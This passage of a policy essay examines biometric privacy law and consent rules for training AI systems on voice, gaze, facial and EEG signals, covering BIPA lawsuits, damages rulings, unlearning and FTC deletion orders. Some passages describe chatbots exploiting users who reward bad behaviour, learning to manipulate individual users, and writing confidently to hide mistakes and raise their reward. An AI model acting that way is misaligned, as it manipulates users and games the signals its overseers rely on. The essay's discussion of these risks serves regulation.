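| Google or its parent, Alphabet | Adams, Kogon, Marin | Illinois |
| Meta | Marin | Illinois |
| ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices | Amer | Illinois |
| Microsoft | Basich | Washington state |
| Suno, Uncharted Labs and Kunlun Tech | Woulard (two), Attack the Sound | Illinois |

Katelin Cruz alleges in her *Class Action Complaint* (December 2025) that Fireflies analysed her voice during an online meeting to tell her apart from the other speakers. Another participant had turned on the Fireflies assistant through the host organisation's account. According to Workplace Privacy Report's *AI Meeting Assistants and Biometric Privacy* (2026), Cruz says she never had a Fireflies account, accepted its terms or gave written consent. Someone who phones a business that uses Hume's voice system would be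 in a similar position. However, telling speakers apart is closer to making a voiceprint than detecting annoyance in a voice is.

In May 2026, a group of Illinois journalists, audiobook narrators and other voice professionals filed nine related lawsuits over publicly available recordings. The defendants include Apple, Meta, Google and NVIDIA. In October, Yelovets stressed in *When a voice becomes data* that the allegations remained unproven.

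In Loevy & Loevy's complaint, *Marin v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), the plaintiffs try to apply a 2008 law to AI training. They allege that Meta extracted voiceprints from hundreds of thousands of hours of speech to build models such as Voicebox, which can imitate a voice from a two-second sample. They also allege that the voiceprints are now "encoded in the parameters" of the models. If so, Meta would be selling access to the voiceprints whenever it sold a product built on the models, which could violate the ban on profiting even if the ban is read narrowly.

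The plaintiffs will have to prove that Voicebox stored their voices. Its ability to copy a voice from a short sample doesn't show that it stored the voice of everyone in its training data, because a model can learn how voices vary in general without keeping a usable record of Carol Marin's. The claim would be harder still to prove for a chatbot rewarded for calming its callers, so plaintiffs in such a case would probably have to focus on how the company obtained the rewards.

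The complaint also argues that Meta knows how to get consent, because it signed contracts with Judi Dench, John Cena and three other celebrities to use their voices. Finding millions of speakers is much harder than negotiating with five celebrities, but *Zellmer* suggests that difficulty is no excuse under BIPA. Asking for permission is also much easier when the speakers are a company's own users.

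According to the complaint, Meta doesn't offer AI voice translation for Reels, its short videos, in Illinois or Texas. The plaintiffs claim that biometric laws are the reason. If so, the laws have led Meta to withhold a feature instead of asking for consent.

Customers sued Walmart over voiceprints in August (Robert, 2026, *Walmart faces lawsuit over alleged collection of customers’ voice prints*). In September, *Zoom collected Illinois users' voiceprints without consent* (Richards, 2026) described a case about Zoom's AI assistant. An Illinois resident then sued over faceprints that the chatbot Grok allegedly collected (MediaPost, 2026, *Grok Sued Over Biometric Privacy*).

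Two older cases against Amazon have gone further, with different results. In one, a judge has allowed Illinois residents to sue as a group over Alexa's Voice ID, which recognises people by voice. The two sides were due to begin mediation in October 2026, according to an update that month to *Amazon Alexa Voice ID BIPA Lawsuit* (Levine, 2025). In the other, people who had phoned the financial company John Hancock alleged that Amazon's call-centre service had used another company's technology to take their voiceprints. A federal court in Delaware ruled for Amazon before trial.

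### What a violation costs

The law lets a person recover $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or their actual losses if those are higher. The winner can also recover legal fees. Two Illinois Supreme Court decisions made these modest sums a threat to large companies.

In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), a mother sued because a theme park had taken her son's thumbprint for a season pass. Steptoe's *Listen Up* explains that the Illinois Supreme Court held that people can sue without showing any injury beyond the violation itself. People whose smiles were used as rewards in training AI would therefore not have to prove a further injury, as the FTC would in a similar case. Federal courts still require a concrete injury, so Zellmer lost his separate claim that Meta had no published schedule for destroying data.

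In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), an employee had scanned her fingerprint each time she used a company computer. The court held that every scan created a new claim. White Castle warned that it might owe more than $17 billion. The court replied that damages appeared to be discretionary and invited the legislature to clarify its intentions.

The legislature did so in August 2024. Under the amended law, a company that repeatedly collects the same identifier from the same person by the same method commits a single violation, for which the person can recover once at most. For someone scanned 500 times through negligence, the sum changes from

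500 × $1,000 = $500,000

to $1,000. In April 2026, in *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (Brennan, 2026), the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit, which includes Illinois, applied the new limit to cases that were already pending. Reginald Clay, a truck driver, said that the railroad had scanned his fingerprints about 1,500 times. At $5,000 a scan he could have sought $7.5 million, but he can now recover at most $5,000 for those scans.

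The legislature didn't specify whether the amendment covered pending cases. Under Illinois law, a change to people's rights and duties generally applies only to the future, while a change to remedies also applies to cases in progress. The plaintiffs argued that turning thousands of violations into one changed their rights. The court disagreed, because the legislature had altered only the section on damages. It also pointed out that the ruling in *Cothron* covered when claims arise, which affects the deadline for suing, but did not require defendants to pay for each scan. Plaintiffs could therefore threaten to seek the $500,000, but the courts had never guaranteed it.

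The Illinois Supreme Court could still disagree with the Seventh Circuit, since a federal court can only predict how it would interpret state law. After the ruling, Thompson Coburn's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively* noted that the state's appellate courts hadn't addressed the issue.

A person may still be able to recover more than once. The limit on disclosure claims applies to each recipient separately, so a company that negligently broke the law by collecting someone's face scan and sending it to three partners could owe $4,000 for one collection and three disclosures. The plaintiffs in *Marin* seek damages under each of BIPA's five main provisions, which would total $5,000 to $25,000 per person. They cite *Clay*, but that case was about repeated scans and didn't decide whether damages under different provisions can be added together.

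The change matters more for continuous sensing than for fingerprint readers. A camera that scanned a user's face ten times a second would make 36,000 scans in an hour. At $1,000 per scan, the company could owe that user $36 million. Under the amended law, it would owe $1,000 whether it watched the user for an hour or a year. After the first unlawful scan, the company has little financial reason under BIPA to stop.

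Total damages now depend mainly on how many people a company records. Recording a million Illinois users could still lead to $1 billion in damages. A developer that trained a reward model on the faces of 20 people would risk only $20,000 for negligent collection, plus legal fees, even if that model were then used to train a chatbot with millions of users.

### What settlements can't prove

Meta agreed to pay $650 million to settle a BIPA case about Tag Suggestions, the feature that the Ninth Circuit also considered in *Zellmer*. Zellmer lost, but the two outcomes don't contradict each other, because the settlement covered Facebook users whose face templates the company had stored, and Zellmer was not a user. The settlement doesn't prove that Tag Suggestions broke the law.

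Companies settle for many reasons, including the cost of a trial and the risk of losing. A settlement normally does not determine what the software did or whether the law covered it. If one of the companies in the voice cases settles, the settlement will not establish that training a model on speech creates voiceprints.

Settlement size is also a poor measure of a case's strength. *BIPA Amendment Precluding Per-Scan Recovery Held Retroactive*, by Shook, Hardy & Bacon, a firm that defends companies, says that plaintiffs' lawyers used the threat of "annihilative damages" to inflate their demands after *Cothron*. Settlements from that period may therefore overstate what a similar case is worth now. The *Marin* complaint exaggerates in saying that Meta has paid the three largest biometric privacy settlements in American history. The third was $68.5 million, less than the $100 million Google agreed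 to pay in 2022 over face grouping in Google Photos.

### Private lawsuits or a state attorney general

Supporters of private lawsuits see them as a way to hold AI companies to account when regulators don't act. Sarah Schmidt, a lawyer at BLB&G, a firm that represents investors, believes the voice cases could make companies more accountable for how they train AI, and says that people outside Illinois need broader legislation (BLB&G, 2026). Lawsuits can also force companies to disclose how their systems work. The public knows how Facebook's face signatures worked partly because Meta had to defend them in court.

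Businesses object that the law punishes technical mistakes that hurt nobody, and that lawyers can gain more from it than their clients. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) led a coalition that urged the Seventh Circuit to limit damages in pending cases. Even the Illinois Supreme Court said in *Cothron* that nothing in the law suggested the legislature wanted to destroy businesses.

The objection to damages for every scan was convincing, but the amendment has largely resolved it. The case for private lawsuits is especially strong for involuntary signals, because people can't easily notice that a company is collecting them or prove a loss. Fixed damages of $1,000 remove the need to prove a loss, but people still can't sue over a scan they don't know about.

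Only the attorney general can sue under Texas's biometric law, and can seek up to $25,000 for each violation. The law covers much the same identifiers as BIPA and requires notice and consent, though not a written release. Meta agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion in 2024 over facial recognition, and Google agreed to pay $1.375 billion in 2025 to settle claims that included its handling of faces and voices.

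These sums show that a state can put heavy pressure on a company without private lawsuits. But Texas passed its law in 2001 and didn't sue anyone under it until 2022, when it sued Meta. Settlement money also goes to the state, not directly to the people whose faces or voices the company used.

Since January 2026, Texas's biometric law has also let companies use biometric identifiers to develop or train an AI system without following the law's usual rules, unless someone uses the system to identify a specific person. This exemption would probably cover a chatbot trained on Texans' smiles and much of the training that the voice professionals are challenging in Illinois.

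## Consent rules for training on involuntary signals

Most laws that restrict training on bodily signals rely on consent, but agreeing to wear a sensor is different from agreeing to everything it records. Someone who puts on an EEG headset can't choose each reaction, know what later software will extract from the recording, or edit the recording before the company receives it.

The Council of Europe warned in its 2025 draft that "subconscious brain activity" makes truly informed consent harder. Stanford Law School's *Who Owns Digital Thoughts* (2026) adds that consent may not be enough when a technology makes probabilistic inferences about mental states that people can't fully understand or control.

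### The comparison with medicine

Patients seem to consent routinely to measurements they can't control. Nobody can choose their cholesterol level during a blood test or edit it before the laboratory sees it. In a sleep study, technicians record a patient's brain activity, eye movements and breathing all night, and the patient can't withhold any of it. We accept consent in both cases as valid, so a lack of control over each measurement isn't enough to invalidate consent.

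But medical consent usually comes with limits. A sleep clinic records a patient overnight to find out why they sleep badly, and its doctors have a duty to act in the patient's interest. A chatbot company might record people for months, mainly for its own benefit. Unlike a clinic doing a blood test, it might also use what it collects to change a system that then talks to the same people.

The Council of Europe's draft separates consent to a medical procedure from consent to the use of the resulting data, and advises against making either a condition of the other. A sleep patient should therefore be able to agree to the electrodes and still refuse to let the clinic reuse the recording.

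*Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (Hanley, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) warns that reusing data can violate people's expectations even when they gave it for research, and cites the case of the Havasupai Tribe in Arizona. In the 1990s, members of the tribe gave blood for what they understood to be diabetes research. Scientists later used the samples to study schizophrenia and the tribe's ancestry. In 2010, Arizona State University agreed to pay $700,000 and return the samples.

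Hanley and colleagues argue that new methods make brain recordings much easier to reuse. Developers used to need labelled examples for every task, so they mostly used recordings of seizures to train software to detect seizures. A brain foundation model learns general patterns by predicting missing stretches of unlabelled recordings, and developers can then adapt it to a new task with very little data. One such model, BrainWave, learned to detect early-stage Alzheimer's disease from five examples. Emotiv, the company that lost the Chilean case, has trained a foundation model on hospital EEG recordings and its own data.

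The comparison with medicine therefore supports consent to record particular signals for a particular purpose, but not for uses the company thinks of later. Users' inability to edit their signals is easier to fix. A headset could hold each day's reactions until the evening and let the wearer delete an hour at a time. Hardly anyone can read their own EEG, but most people can remember when they had a family argument and could delete that hour.

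### Rules for kinds of data or rules for uses

The neural data laws single out the most revealing kinds of data for protection. In *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind* (2026), Daniel Solove, a law professor at George Washington University, accepts that protecting neural data is necessary but considers it far from sufficient. He criticises state definitions that leave out the peripheral nervous system, but his larger objection is that companies can learn a great deal about people's minds from other data. The hidden-sensing experiment supports him, since the chatbot in it received only heart rate and pupil size.

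Later the same month, in *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law* (2026), Solove extended the argument to consent. He cites a 2012 report that the retailer Target had identified pregnant customers from purchases such as unscented lotion and vitamins. The shoppers thought they were revealing only that they had bought lotion. Solove concludes that consent "becomes a farce" if a company can infer facts that people didn't agree to share. If legislators treat data as sensitive whenever it could reveal something sensitive, almost all data will qualify, but if they ignore inferences, companies can infer what they aren't allowed to collect.

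Solove argues in *Data Is What Data Does* (2024) that privacy law should focus on harm and risk instead of the nature of the data. The World Economic Forum (2025) similarly recommends rules against harmful inferences "regardless of the data source", so that a company can't avoid them by switching sensors.

In *Govern neurodata by how it's used, not where it's from* (The Transmitter, 2026), José M. Muñoz of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argues for regulating uses of neurodata, to protect scientists as well as the people they record. He begins with the Chilean ruling against Emotiv, a case in which he contributed to a brief supporting Guido Girardi. Girardi's complaint was about how Emotiv could use his recordings, and it would have been just as strong if the headset had recorded his pulse. Muñoz adds that definitions of neurodata differ between states, which creates problems for basic researchers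 who collect and share recordings. A rule about uses could restrict a company that trains a sales chatbot on EEG without burdening a laboratory that studies memory.

There are still strong reasons to regulate by category of data. A rule about uses restrains a company only after it has the recordings, when a thief could already steal them or a new owner could use them for something else. Regulators can also spot electrodes more easily than a reward computed inside a company. *Integrating Mental Privacy within Data Protection Laws* (2024) argues that general privacy rules often fail to protect mental privacy and that legislatures should write specific rules for neural information, as they have for genetic information.

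How much brain recordings differ from other personal data depends partly on how well software can decode them. Szoszkiewicz and Yuste, in *Mental privacy*, report that consumer devices worn on the scalp can be used to infer attention, emotion and even sexual orientation. The decoders in the training experiments were much less capable, and several barely worked on new people. But better decoders could later be used on recordings made today, which is a good reason to protect those recordings now.

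The comparison with genetic information also suggests that legislators can both define a category of data and forbid certain uses of it. The US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 does this for health insurers and employers. A list of forbidden uses can leave gaps, though, and the Act doesn't cover life insurance. A law on AI training could define involuntary signals broadly, require consent to collect them for training, and forbid a few kinds of reward even when users consent.

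*Murky Consent* (Solove, 2024) describes consent in privacy law as largely a set of fictions and proposes keeping it but giving it less force. In Solove's summary, a company that relies on consent would have duties to obtain it appropriately, respect people's reasonable expectations, be loyal to them and avoid unreasonable risk. The duty of loyalty could stop a company from rewarding a chatbot for wearing down its users' resistance, whatever they had agreed to. The duty to respect expectations is less dependable, because if training on wearers' reactions became standard for headsets, people would come to expect it. Elvy (2024), in an invited response, also accepts that consent has limits but looks for ways to make it more meaningful.

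### Five possible rules

The table compares five rules a legislature could adopt for training on involuntary signals.

| Rule | What it permits | Who bears the burden | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on using reactions as rewards | Login, control by gaze, and live adaptation | Developers, and people who can't easily give feedback another way | Companies use reactions indirectly, and live persuasion continues |
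| Separate opt-in for training | Training on people who agree to that purpose | Users, who have to understand the request | People agree without understanding, or those who agree aren't typical |
| Paid, ethically reviewed panels only | Training on recruits' reactions but not customers' | The company, which pays, and the recruits, who give up some privacy | People sell data because they need money, and a small group shapes the system for everyone |
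| On-device learning | A personal model that learns without sending recordings to the company | Device makers, and users if the model learns something harmful | A model learns to manipulate its user where nobody can see it |
| Purpose limits | Rewards for correcting errors, but not for engagement or persuasion | Companies, which must show what a reward does, and regulators, who must check | A model finds a harmful way to earn a permitted reward |

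A ban would affect chatbot developers little at present, because there is little experimental evidence that these signals improve chatbots. Mouse tracking helped chatbots more than gaze tracking did, and EEG hardly improved the finished language model in the one experiment that tested it. A ban would mainly harm people who can't speak or move, for whom a brain signal may be the best available feedback. Legislators could make an exception for them.

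Drafting an effective ban would be harder. A company could train one network to predict frowns, use it to label pairs of answers, and then train a chatbot on those pairs with DPO, which has no separate reward model. The company could then truthfully say that it never used a frown as a reward. To close this gap, the ban would have to cover any training signal derived from people's reactions. It would still not cover live adaptation, although the most direct evidence that bodily signals can help a chatbot persuade people comes from a live system.

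If only 1% of a million users opted in, a company would have 10,000 participants, far more than any of the experiments that trained models on gaze, faces or brain signals. Companies may still object that too few users would agree, but the quality of the agreement is a bigger concern, since people can know about a sensor without understanding what a chatbot does with its readings. People who opt in may also trust the company more than others do, so users who distrust it would be underrepresented in the training data.

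Hanley and colleagues suggest that an honest request for brain data would have to explicitly mention training general-purpose models, reuse in other fields, and later applications that are still unknown and may be commercial. The phrase "future research" would be too vague. Such a request is much better than a promise to "improve our services", but it still asks people to agree to uses that nobody can yet describe. An end date on the consent would help, because the company would have to ask again when it knew more.

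A company that uses a panel can explain the training to its members face to face, and its customers never need to switch on a sensor. Hanley and colleagues doubt that paying individuals should become the normal way to get brain data. They worry that payment turns bodies and health histories into sources of income and puts particular pressure on marginalised people to sell something they would rather keep private. A company could reduce this pressure by paying people for their time and letting them keep the money if they later withhold their recordings.

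Ethical review also has a gap, because under US federal research rules, review boards should not count the long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained as a risk of the research. A board could protect 20 participants in an EEG study without considering how a chatbot trained on their reactions might affect 20 million users. Participant panels can also be unrepresentative. Hanley and colleagues note that EEG equipment works poorly with some hairstyles, which has led researchers to exclude people.

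On-device learning is the best of the five at keeping recordings private. To improve a shared model, each device can send the company only its changes to the model's weights, and the company can average them. Individual changes may still reveal something about a user, so the system has to combine many people's changes before anyone can inspect them.

A personal model offers much less protection from manipulation. Chatbots trained on simulated users' ratings learned to identify the 2% of users who would reward bad behaviour. A personal model has only one user, so it may learn that person's weaknesses without having to single anyone out. An outside auditor can test one shared chatbot, but not a million personal models that have each changed differently. Device makers could allow the personal model to change only certain things, such as the length and layout of answers, and provide a reset button.

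Purpose limits deal with manipulation most directly, but a reward designed for a good purpose can still favour worse answers. Suppose one chatbot makes 10 mistakes in 100 answers, and readers notice six. A second makes 12, but it writes so confidently that readers notice only three. If each noticed mistake produces an error-related potential, and the reward subtracts a point for each potential, the second chatbot scores three points higher despite making more mistakes. A regulator would have to require separate fact-checking to find out whether training had reduced the mistakes or made them harder to notice.

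The same signal can also serve both permitted and forbidden purposes. The Council of Europe's draft acknowledges that it is difficult to isolate only the information needed for one purpose from a continuous flow of neural data. An EEG recording collected to find mistakes may also show when the wearer was bored, which a company would want to know if it were trying to keep people talking.

A legislature could combine these rules. Purpose limits on a panel, for instance, would address the effects on later users that an ethics board might ignore.

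### China's draft rule on separate consent

In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that behave like people, such as companion chatbots. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that the draft would have required providers to get each user's separate consent before training on data from their interactions. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction* says the draft applied the same rule to sensitive personal information and was stricter for minors. It calls the requirement burdensome because nearly all consumer AI products in mainland China train on users' data by default and let them opt out.

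The final rules took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). It is unclear whether they kept the draft's rule on training. A summary by GMT8 Press describes a requirement for explicit consent before a company may "provide" interaction data. If "provide" means giving the data to someone else, the requirement wouldn't stop a company from training on its own users' conversations.

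The law firm Latham & Watkins concludes that the final rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but probably not internal research or foreign providers. The draft is therefore a precedent for separate consent, but not evidence that Chinese companies now ask for it. It is also uncertain whether "interaction data" would include a user's gaze or pulse.

### Withdrawing after a model has learned

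A person who withdraws consent may want four things removed: the recordings, any decoder calibrated to them, the shared model that predicts people's reactions, and the effects of these on the chatbot. The company can delete the first two if it has kept track of the copies. The other two combine contributions from many people. Each training step slightly changes a very large number of weights, and later steps build on those changes, so the company can't find one person's reactions in the model and remove them.

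Methods for removing the influence of particular data are known as machine unlearning. The only sure method is to train the model again without that data. To make this cheaper, a developer can divide the data into, say, 20 pieces, train a separate model on each, and combine their outputs. When one person withdraws, only one of the 20 models needs retraining. But if 50 people withdraw at random, the expected share of models affected is

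1 − (1 − 1/20)⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

so the company has to retrain 18 or 19 of the 20, and most of the saving disappears. It could process withdrawals in batches, but people would then have to wait.

Other methods adjust the finished model to resemble one that was never trained on the data. Their success is hard to prove, especially for reactions such as frowns, which leave no memorised text for a tester to look for.

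Training on live reactions also makes it harder to remove one person's influence from a model. Suppose Anna's reactions in January make a chatbot more concise, and in February the company trains it on Ben's reactions to the shorter answers. To remove Anna's influence completely, the company would need to know how Ben would have reacted to the longer answers he never saw. The stored data doesn't include those reactions, so retraining on it isn't enough. A developer that uses a fixed set of recordings from a panel avoids this problem.

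Removing one person's data from a chatbot trained on a million people would usually make no noticeable difference. Withdrawal is still valuable because it stops further recording and keeps the person's data out of the next model. A company could promise to delete the recordings and the personal decoder within days, exclude the person's data from every later training run, and retire older models by a stated date. Before asking for consent, it should also admit that it can't fully undo past training.

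Regulators can avoid the problem of unlearning by ordering a company to delete the whole model. The best-known early example is the Federal Trade Commission's 2021 settlement with Everalbum, which ran the photo-storage app Ever. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had told users it wouldn't apply face recognition to their photos unless they turned it on, although for most of them it was on by default and they couldn't turn it off. The company had also used faces from users' photos to develop face recognition technology and kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts.

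Everalbum had to delete the photos and videos of users who had deactivated their accounts, the face data of users who hadn't expressly consented, and any models or algorithms it had developed with users' photos or videos. The FTC didn't need to show how much any one person had contributed to the models. It reached settlements with similar terms with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, in 2022 over children's data, and with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023 over face recognition in its shops.

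Antonopoulos notes in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the FTC's powers can extend to neural data, so a headset maker that secretly trained on its customers' EEG could face an order like Everalbum's. But these orders respond to alleged wrongdoing, so they don't help someone who consented properly and later changed their mind. They also came from settlements, so no court decided how far such a remedy can go. Deleting a general chatbot because a fraction of its training used reactions would be a much bigger step than deleting a face recognition model. A regulator might instead order the company to delete the reward model and return to a version of the chatbot from before that training.

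### One headset in three places

Suppose an American company sells a headset with an AI assistant. It records the wearer's gaze, voice and EEG, and trains the next version of the assistant on them. Its customers are adults in Illinois, California and Germany. Before training, the company would need the following:

- In Illinois, a written release that mentions training, if it takes voiceprints or scans irises or faces. The biometric law requires nothing for the EEG.
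- In California, a notice, a risk assessment and, if the company uses the EEG to infer characteristics about users, a way for them to limit that use.
- In Germany, consent to training that is separate from consent to use the headset, and explicit for the EEG and for reactions to sensitive conversations. It would also need consent to take the data from the device.

The same brain response to the same bad answer could therefore require no permission in Illinois, a chance to object in California and explicit consent in Germany. Hanley and colleagues recommend the strictest terms as an interim default when developers combine brain data collected under different rules. A company that used recordings from all three places to train one assistant would then ask everyone for the consent that Germany requires. A single consent request would also be easier to manage, because the company could handle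 every withdrawal in the same way.

The company might prefer to leave its German customers out of the training. Those customers would keep their recordings private, but their assistant would have learned what people like from Americans' reactions.

The headset's microphone also picks up the voices of people who never bought the headset. If the company made a voiceprint of a wearer's friend in Illinois, it would probably need a release from the friend too. The company would do better to have the headset discard other people's voices before storing or sending anything, although the software would first have to tell the voices apart.
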